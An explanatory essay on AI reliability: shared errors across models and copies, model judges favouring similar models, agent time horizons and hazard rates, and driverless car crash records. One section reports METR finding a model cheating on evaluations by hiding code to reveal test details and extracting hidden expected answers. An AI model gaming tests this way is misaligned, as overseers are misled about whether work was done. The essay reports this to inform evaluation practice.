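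This randomness can help operators find mistakes. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) gave four AI agents the same tasks repeatedly and compared their sequences of actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different sequences per task, and all four models tended to be more consistent on tasks they got right. This is probably partly because harder tasks cause both inconsistency and errors. Consistency was still linked to accuracy among tasks of medium difficulty, but there were only 32 of those.

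Other errors look random only because people don't know the rule behind them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trained a small network on an artificial task that required it to sort part of its input into categories. Its predictions were almost perfect on ordinary inputs, but on specially constructed ones some of its probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points. The inputs it had sorted wrongly were concentrated near the cutoffs between categories. These mistakes would have looked scattered to someone who didn't know the cutoffs.

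The cutoffs explained only part of the network's failures, and the researchers could find the cutoffs because they had built the task. With a large model, nobody usually knows which intermediate steps a task requires or whether the model carries them out. Wrong answers can still show that errors are systematic. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and some Claude models picked the same wrong option more often than chance would explain.

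*GENSTRAT* (2026) offers a way to estimate how much unevenness remains after accounting for a simple rule. The study measured how well language models played different strategy games and predicted each model's strength in a game from five characteristics of that game, using only its results in the other games. The remaining error has a variance, from which the researchers subtracted the part due to imprecise measurement:

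local jaggedness = √(variance of prediction errors − average squared measurement error)

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the result is set to zero. When the data for nine models was split into random halves, Llama 3.3 70B was the most jagged in both, at 0.34 and 0.36. Qwen 3.5 came second, at 0.18 and 0.16. The rankings of all nine models agreed only moderately between the halves, with a correlation of 0.57, so the measure does not yet separate most models reliably. A high value can mean either that the failures follow no rule or that they follow one the five characteristics do not capture.

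The errors McCoy and colleagues found are easier to anticipate, because an operator can estimate how common a text is before asking the question. Failures to follow a long path through a picture are also easier to anticipate, once the operator knows that a model has this weakness. Repeating a question will expose errors that come and go, but if an error follows a fixed rule, the model may give the same wrong answer every time. To find that kind of error, an operator has to change the case, for instance to one whose right answer is less common or lies closer to a cutoff.

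## Errors shared by every copy

When a model makes a systematic mistake, every copy of it makes the same mistake. Two pumps from the same production line differ slightly in metal and wear, so they rarely fail in the same minute, and two clerks rarely make the same slip on the same form. Copies of a model contain exactly the same numbers, so if one misreads a scan, they all will, unless the calculation involves chance. A carmaker that finds such a fault in one vehicle may have to recall every vehicle that uses the same model.

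Identical errors are a particular problem when one component is supposed to catch another's failures. The National Academies report lists redundancy (installing spare components) among the basic tools of safety-critical design, but warns that learned components will require new defences.

### One cause, several failures

Suppose a plant has two pumps, and each fails to start in 1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in 0.01% of attempts. But a flood could stop both, or a mechanic could fit the same wrong seal to each. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in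 triplicate.

The simplest way to estimate the risk is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the rest are independent. For two components that each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this gives 0.11%, about eleven times the figure for independent pumps. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the shared causes alone would still give a one-in-a-thousand chance of all three failing. If the pumps failed independently, that chance would be one in a million. Engineers can reduce β by using pumps from different makers, installing them in different rooms or having different crews maintain them.

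If two copies of a model receive the same input and neither uses randomness, they make the same errors (β is 1), so the second copy adds no protection. Giving the copies different inputs, such as views from two cameras, may help, because the model may misread a scene from one angle but not from another.

### Two checkers with partly shared errors

Two different models, or a model and a person, usually share some errors but not all. Suppose two checkers each miss a share p of the faults they look for, and their misses have a correlation of r. Score each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The chance that both miss is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages, p², plus their covariance. The covariance is r times the variance of a single score, p(1 − p), so

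chance that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

When both checkers miss equally often, r is the same number as the error consistency κ used to compare people with image networks.

| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 5% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

If two checkers each miss 5% of faults and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same fault about ten times as often as they would if their misses were independent. The second checker will miss just over half of the faults that got past the first. If each checker misses only 1% of faults, the same correlation makes a double miss about fifty times as likely as it would be under independence. Better checkers still let fewer faults through, but an operator who assumes independence will underestimate the rate of double misses by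 a larger factor when the checkers are good than when they are poor.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers tried to make programs fail independently through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently by having 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

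Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found by then all involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked them up from the same teachers.

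One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They tested only one problem, with programs of about a thousand lines at most. They concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that the method is useless.

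Testing cannot easily show whether the programs in a life-critical system fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the high reliability such systems need. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million cases, and by the rule of three it would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure to show that the rate is that low.

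Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Shape of Code counted joint failures separately for each language and found between 424 and 426 in each. Since there were only 429 in total, nearly all the same inputs must have caused joint failures in every language.

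Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought ambiguity had caused none of theirs. If unclear specifications do cause shared failures, an operator who gives several models the same unclear instruction should expect them to misunderstand it in the same way.

Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million cases on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems. Voting among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all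 the programs came from one model, voting delivered less than 30% of the possible improvement. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

### Different models, the same wrong answers

Language models from different companies also share mistakes outside programming. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used stored answers from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option.

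| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not the r in the two-checker formula. They show how often an operator comparing the two wrong answers would see no disagreement. If two models are both wrong on 2.6% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they give matching wrong answers to about 1.6% of all questions.

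Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two. An operator who buys from two suppliers may therefore get models that share more errors than expected.

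Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that extends error consistency. The new measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that models assign to all the options, not only their top choices. For each question, the observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

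Some of this agreement may be harmless. Kim and colleagues point out that one wrong option can be closer to the truth than another, and better models may prefer it for that reason. Neither study measured how often people who get the same question wrong pick the same option. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but Ron and colleagues found shared failures in newer models in their coding experiment.

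Shared errors can also affect someone who deals with many organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable rather than wrongly rejected. In a further simulation, employers hired the best applicants when they used the newest models. These models made more similar errors than a random mix, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, may make hiring biases more alike across models, especially biases about age.

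### Models that mark each other's work

Because people can't read everything that models produce, developers often have one model judge another's answers. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself and reject right answers that it doesn't know. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

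Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others on up to 8,707 questions, and the judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. One judge, a large version of Alibaba's Qwen, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which the researchers could score against the correct answers, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its score averaged 0.84. Part of this arose because similar models were often more accurate, but after the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

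A second model's approval is weaker evidence than a second signature from someone who errs independently, and choosing the second model from another company only partly solves the problem. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure each judge model's errors separately for each model it assesses. An operator could do this with a few hundred past cases, counting how many of the first model's mistakes the second one catches. Goel and colleagues note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with a known result does not have to rely on a model's interpretation of the code.

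### A partner that errs elsewhere

A person can be a more useful partner for a model than a second model. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five image networks separately sorted 4,800 noisy pictures into 16 categories. A statistical procedure then combined the answers in pairs, giving more weight to confident ones. The scores behind the answers were less correlated between a person and a network (about 0.4) than between two people (about 0.7) or two networks (0.65 to 0.75).

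Steyvers and colleagues worked out when a mixed pair beats both two people and two machines. Let d measure how far a classifier's score for the right category stands out from its scores for the wrong ones, relative to the noise in those scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of the two partners, which is a different quantity from the correlation r between their misses. The strength of each pair is then

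two people: d_H × √(2 / (1 + ρ_HH))

person and machine: √((d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ_HM × d_H × d_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²))

The first formula also applies to a pair of machines, using their own values of d and ρ. The mixed pair is the most accurate if its strength is greater than that of either other pair.

Suppose a person has a d of 1 and a machine has a d of 0.9. The researchers used correlations of 0.62 between people, 0.71 between machines and 0.33 between a person and a machine. Two people then have a combined d of 1.11, two machines 0.97, and a person and a machine 1.17. The person gains more from the weaker machine than from a colleague as good as they are, because the machine's errors overlap less with their own.

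This works only if the partners are close enough in ability. The table, calculated from the same formulas, shows how much their abilities can differ while the mixed pair still performs better.

| Correlation between person and machine | Machine's d as a share of the person's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48% to 243% |
| 0.33 | 79% to 139% |
| 0.62, as between two people | 100% to 106% |

In the experiment, mixed pairs were right about the noisiest pictures 63.6% of the time when the procedure used only their answers. This rose to 74.8% when it also used both partners' confidence and allowed for the categories each tended to confuse.

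*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that image classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as one another, even when the researchers trained them on different people's labels or gave them different network designs. The thirteen classifiers were between 84.5% and 90% accurate on small photographs, while three sets of human labels were 82% to 83% correct. People were still more accurate than the machines on pictures where the machines had low confidence, and a simple method of combining a person with a machine beat people alone, machines alone and pairs of machines.

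In both studies a procedure combined the answers, but at work a person usually sees the model's answer and then decides. The person may give too much weight to a model that agrees with them, forgetting that both may be relying on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect. Such teams' results also depend on whether people can tell when to overrule the model.

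### Easier to anticipate, less useful as a second opinion

Training a model to err more like a person moves it down the last table. At a correlation of 0.62, a person would do better with a second person than with a machine even slightly weaker than they are, and a machine more than 6% stronger than the person would do better with another machine. Steyvers and colleagues note that making a model's predictions independent of human ones conflicts with building models that imitate human thinking.

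Whether a model should make human-like errors or different ones depends on its job. If it works alone and a supervisor checks only a sample of its output, human-like errors are better because the supervisor can guess where to look. If it serves as a second reader in a hospital, errors that differ from a person's are more useful.

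## How failures build up over long tasks

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, that let it carry out many steps unaided. A single bad step can spoil hours of work, so an operator who gives an agent a long job needs to know how the risk of failure changes along the way. The risk could rise with time, as it does for ageing parts, or stay constant, as it does when failures come from chance events. It could also be concentrated early, as it is in a batch of pumps with a few defective units.

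### Measuring tasks in human working time

Researchers usually describe an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the horizon. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred software tasks, and for most tasks METR averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs the agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the human time increases. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

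A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are also self-contained and a program can score them, which is not true of most office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the horizons with figures that AI companies have published about their own research work. He puts the 80% horizon for that work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

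The measurements are least certain for the strongest models, because few tasks are hard enough to make them fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The analyses below use METR's data from before the November update.

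### A constant risk per minute

The simplest account of these results is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

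This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p gives the longest task that the agent completes at that rate:

t = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2

For p = 80%, t is 0.32h, or about a third of the 50% horizon. For p = 99%, it is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

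Ord suggests that long tasks may consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed. A constant risk of failure per unit of time would also suggest that agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes, since any failed subtask would make the whole task fail.

Measured 80% horizons tend to be shorter than a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error. METR gave the 50% horizon of the later Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours, and Naam puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours, so the ratio is at most a quarter. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted curves to METR's data, and these imply a ratio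 of about an eighth for GPT-5.2 and a tenth for Claude Opus 4.6. A constant hazard that is the same for every task doesn't produce ratios that low.

### Does the risk fall as the task goes on?

A falling hazard would produce lower ratios. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, in which a shape parameter k below 1 means a falling hazard. Every model had a k below 1, and the leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9. For people who attempted the same tasks, k was about 0.37. Larger models failed less often overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

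In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this result in February 2026 and withdrew his claim that the hazard is constant. He took a k of about 0.6 as typical for agents. The table shows what different values of k would mean for a worker with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Shape k | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
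| 0.6 (typical agent) | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | 28 minutes | under a second | 31% |

For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but they diverge for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's, so an operator who needs 99% reliability can't get a trustworthy figure from either.

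A falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. Hamilton suggested that agents succeed by overcoming problems along the way, and that people are better at correcting their errors. But the hazard of a batch of pumps also falls when the defective ones break first, although no pump improves with use. Similarly, some tasks may be harder than others, and agents may fail the harder ones early.

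### Two kinds of task and one misleading curve

Suppose an operator gives an agent equal numbers of routine and tricky tasks at every length. Each kind has its own constant hazard, and the agent's half-life is 20 hours on routine tasks and one hour on tricky ones. The last column shows what a single constant hazard would predict from the overall result for one-hour tasks.

| Task length | Routine tasks | Tricky tasks | All tasks | Single constant hazard |
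|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 93% | 25% | 59% | 54% |
| 4 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% | 8% |

The hazard doesn't fall as a task goes on in either kind of task. It only appears to fall when the results for all tasks are combined, because nearly all the successes among the longer tasks are on routine ones, where the hazard was low from the beginning.

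Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and also pointed out that the human curve combines people of different ability. Zhao proved that when a curve of the kind METR and Hamilton use appears to show a falling hazard, a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising hazards could have produced it. In the extreme case, an agent might complete every task of one kind up to a certain length and fail every longer one. If that limit varied enough from one kind to another, overall success would still decline gradually. No amount of data from single runs could distinguish between these explanations.

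Running the same task twice can help show whether tasks differ in difficulty. In the example, the chance that the agent completes a two-hour task twice in a row is 93% × 93% for a routine task and 25% × 25% for a tricky one, which averages 47%. If all two-hour tasks were equally hard, the chance would be lower, at 59% × 59%, or 35%.

Operators can also use the 47% figure to tell whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling, by finding the length of task that the agent completes 47% of the time in a single attempt. An agent that does a two-hour task twice faces the first two hours of risk twice. If the hazard is constant, that is the same risk as one four-hour task, so the matching task is four hours long. If the hazard rises, the third and fourth hours are more dangerous than the first two, so the matching task is shorter than four hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer.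 In Zhao's model, the matching task is 2^(1/k) times as long as the repeated one, so a factor of 2 means a constant hazard, a smaller factor means a rising one and a larger factor means a falling one.

### What repeated runs of real agents show

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs, covering 170 tasks in an older release and 228 in a newer one. Most of the older tasks also appear in the newer release, so the two are not independent evidence. No model in either release showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in the older release, the factor was clearly below 2, which suggests a rising hazard. It was about 1.35 for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.1 to 1.7, and about 1.2 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

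Results from the newer release are less definite. Using all pairs of runs, Zhao found a factor clearly below 2 for nine of ten leading models. But when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing, rather than tasks with estimated times, the factor was not clearly below 2 for any of the ten.

The test also depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that repeated runs of a task are independent. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, the runs agree more often than they should, and the hazard can seem to rise when it doesn't. To reduce this problem, Zhao also compared runs that METR had started at different times. This was possible for all five leading models in the older release and gave the same result. In the newer release, it was possible for only five of the ten, and three were clearly below 2.

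The calculation also assumes that tasks of different lengths contain the same mix of easy and hard work per human minute. It assumes that METR did not rerun tasks in a way that depended on their difficulty and length together, or on whether earlier runs had succeeded. Finally, it assumes that success across all tasks follows the shape of METR's curve.

Even if these assumptions hold, a factor below 2 need not mean that agents get worse as they work, because longer tasks may be harder for them from the first minute. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths, so the test has to treat an eight-hour task as a longer version of a two-hour task. To tell these explanations apart, Zhao proposes running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task, and inserting errors to see whether the agents recover.

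Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao used AI assistants for much of the mathematics, code and writing, and reports having personally checked the results. The proof that a mixture can make a hazard appear to fall rests on long-established results in statistics. The evidence that hazards rise is much weaker, so it remains unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

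### Watching an agent step by step

Some experiments record when an agent fails as well as whether it finishes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, a language model could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. The researchers counted taking the small reward as a failure. They ran the test 84,540 times with eight models, most of them small or now old.

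About 6% of the runs failed at the start and about 17% failed in total. If 6% of the remaining runs had failed at every step, more than 70% would have failed by the end. So the risk at each step fell steeply, but this is again an average over different cases. The runs covered eight models and 64 sets of conditions, and in some the model had to play a child or someone who craved sweets. The models and roles most likely to give in would do so early, and the runs that remained would be those less likely to fail.

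The models' stated reasons also changed. Impulse or craving accounted for 43% of the early failures but only 16% of the late ones, while fatigue or boredom rose to 20%. The model's weights are the same at the twentieth step as at the first, even though a supervisor might recognise the pattern from a long night shift. Bogdanov and colleagues treat the explanations as text that accompanies a failure, not as evidence of its cause. Models told to play a child mostly gave impulsive reasons, while those playing older people mostly weighed costs and benefits.

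Agents do get worse over a task in one way that resembles accumulating damage. An agent usually works from a record of what it has done so far, so a mistake in the record becomes part of the input for the next step. Zhao cites *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2026) as one direct study of models being misled by their own earlier errors.

A simple calculation shows how such errors could make the hazard rise. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps while its record is clean, and in 5% of steps once the record contains a mistake. A run fails at its second mistake. About 10% of runs then fail within the first 25 steps, and 18% of the remaining runs fail within the next 25. If the first mistake did not make others more likely, these figures would be about 3% and 7%. The hazard rises in both cases because a run that has already made one mistake is closer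 to failure, like a cracked part. A person may also build on an earlier mistake, but an operator can clear an agent's record and restart from the last result that someone has checked, which is harder to do with a colleague's memory.

### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

Repeated runs also separate systematic errors, which recur on every attempt, from random ones. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, then about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would all give the same result only about 3% of the time.

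Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the tasks where its results were mixed. Half of all its runs would then fail, and two thirds of those failures would be on tasks it never completed. An operator who could recognise a failed run and retry it once would raise the success rate from 50% to 58%, and further attempts could not raise it above 67%. If every task instead had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, one retry would raise the rate to 75%.

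The same pattern makes agents more dependable on tasks they have already completed. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in four attempts out of four. It was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, but would have been four times shorter if every task had the same constant hazard. An operator considering an agent for a recurring job can therefore learn more from a few trial runs of that job than from the agent's average over a large set of tasks.

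### When cheating counts as success

All these figures depend on what the testers count as a failure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids, which is a form of the reward hacking described earlier. In one case, the model's preliminary submission contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests its program would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

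| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in other settings.

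For an operator, a program that passes its tests without doing its job is a worse failure than a crash, because the work appears to be finished. A worn bearing can't exploit the way an engineer tests it, and employers deal with cheating by people through rules, supervision and the threat of dismissal. An operator should therefore use the lowest of the three figures as a guide and ask how the testers looked for cheating, since any they missed would still count as success.

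### After a good first hour

Suppose an agent has worked without trouble through the first hour of an eight-hour task, with both times measured by how long the work would take a person. In the example with two kinds of task, its chance of finishing was 38% at the start. A good first hour raises that to 52%, mostly because it raises the probability that the task is routine from 50% to 66%.

If the operator already knew which kind of task it was, they would learn much less from the good hour. The agent would have a 78% chance of finishing the remaining seven hours of a routine task and less than a 1% chance on a tricky one, the same as on a new seven-hour task of that kind. If the hazard rises within a task, the agent is more likely to fail in each remaining hour than it was in the first.

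The operator also has to know that the hour went well. METR's scores show whether an agent completed a task, not when it went wrong, and an agent that misread its instructions in the first ten minutes may go on producing tidy work. Because agents are faster than people, an hour may also cover several hours of human work. The operator knows only that the agent has not stopped until they check an intermediate result, such as by running the half-finished program on a case with a known answer.

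Checks of this kind can also save work. If the hazard is constant and the half-life is eight hours, an agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour job, so an operator who checks only at the end should expect to need two attempts, or 16 hours of work. If the job divides into eight one-hour pieces, the agent completes each piece 92% of the time. An operator who checks every piece and repeats the failed ones should expect to need about 8.7 hours of work, plus the time spent checking. Repeating a piece does not help if the agent gets it wrong every time. The method also requires a job that can be divided, and METR deliberately chose tasks that do not easily split into independent parts.

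## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

A driverless car has brakes and tyres that wear out and learned systems that interpret what its sensors detect, and it shares the road with human drivers. In the United States, companies that run these cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and file a public report when they recall a vehicle or its software. These records show how often people and machines fail on the same roads, and some of the ways they fail. Most of the records concern Waymo, the leading driverless taxi company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet.

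### How often the cars crash

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (about 3 instead of an expected 58) and 82% fewer that caused any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024).

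The human crash rates come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways, give more weight to the parts of a city where their cars drive most, and count every crash regardless of who caused it. Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so the researchers raise the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the rate for Waymo's cars would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The researchers could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

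Waymo produced these figures itself, but it published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and outsiders can repeat the count from public crash reports. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re instead used insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the gap. An analysis in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road.

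Critics object mainly to what the data leave out. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo also acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Even if nobody had died in those 271 million miles, the true rate could, by the rule of three, be as high as 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the overall US rate.

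Tesla claims on its website that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since mid-2025, according to KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). The claim covers only injuries the cars caused, so it is not comparable with Waymo's count.

### The crashes that the cars avoid

People often crash because they are drunk, half asleep, speeding or looking at a phone. Software doesn't get drunk, tired or distracted, and it speeds only if its developers allow it to. The table gives Waymo's figures for the six kinds of injury crash that the company would expect human drivers to have most often.

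| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| One vehicle moving sideways into another | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Waymo's cars have almost no single-vehicle crashes, as one would expect of a driver that never falls asleep. But nobody knows how many of the avoided crashes a drunk or tired person would have caused, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk or tired. For the same reason, Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone. To match Waymo's cars, those drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's.

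Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. They include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind, but the published totals do not show how many, or whether the Waymo car had braked unexpectedly.

Quick braking is another advantage. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked car in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. At 6 mph a car has about an eighth of the energy it has at 17. Waymo claims, based on its own estimate, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Two federal agencies are investigating the crash.

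### Two early crashes

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each switch, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing the road. Its developers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk.

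The Uber employee behind the wheel was looking at a phone. The investigators concluded that an attentive person would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Someone who can't tell whether a shape in the dark is a cyclist or a pedestrian can still see that it is moving into the road. The changing labels resemble the way small changes in input can change a machine-learning system's answers, but discarding the earlier positions was a design decision, and a conventional program could have the same fault.

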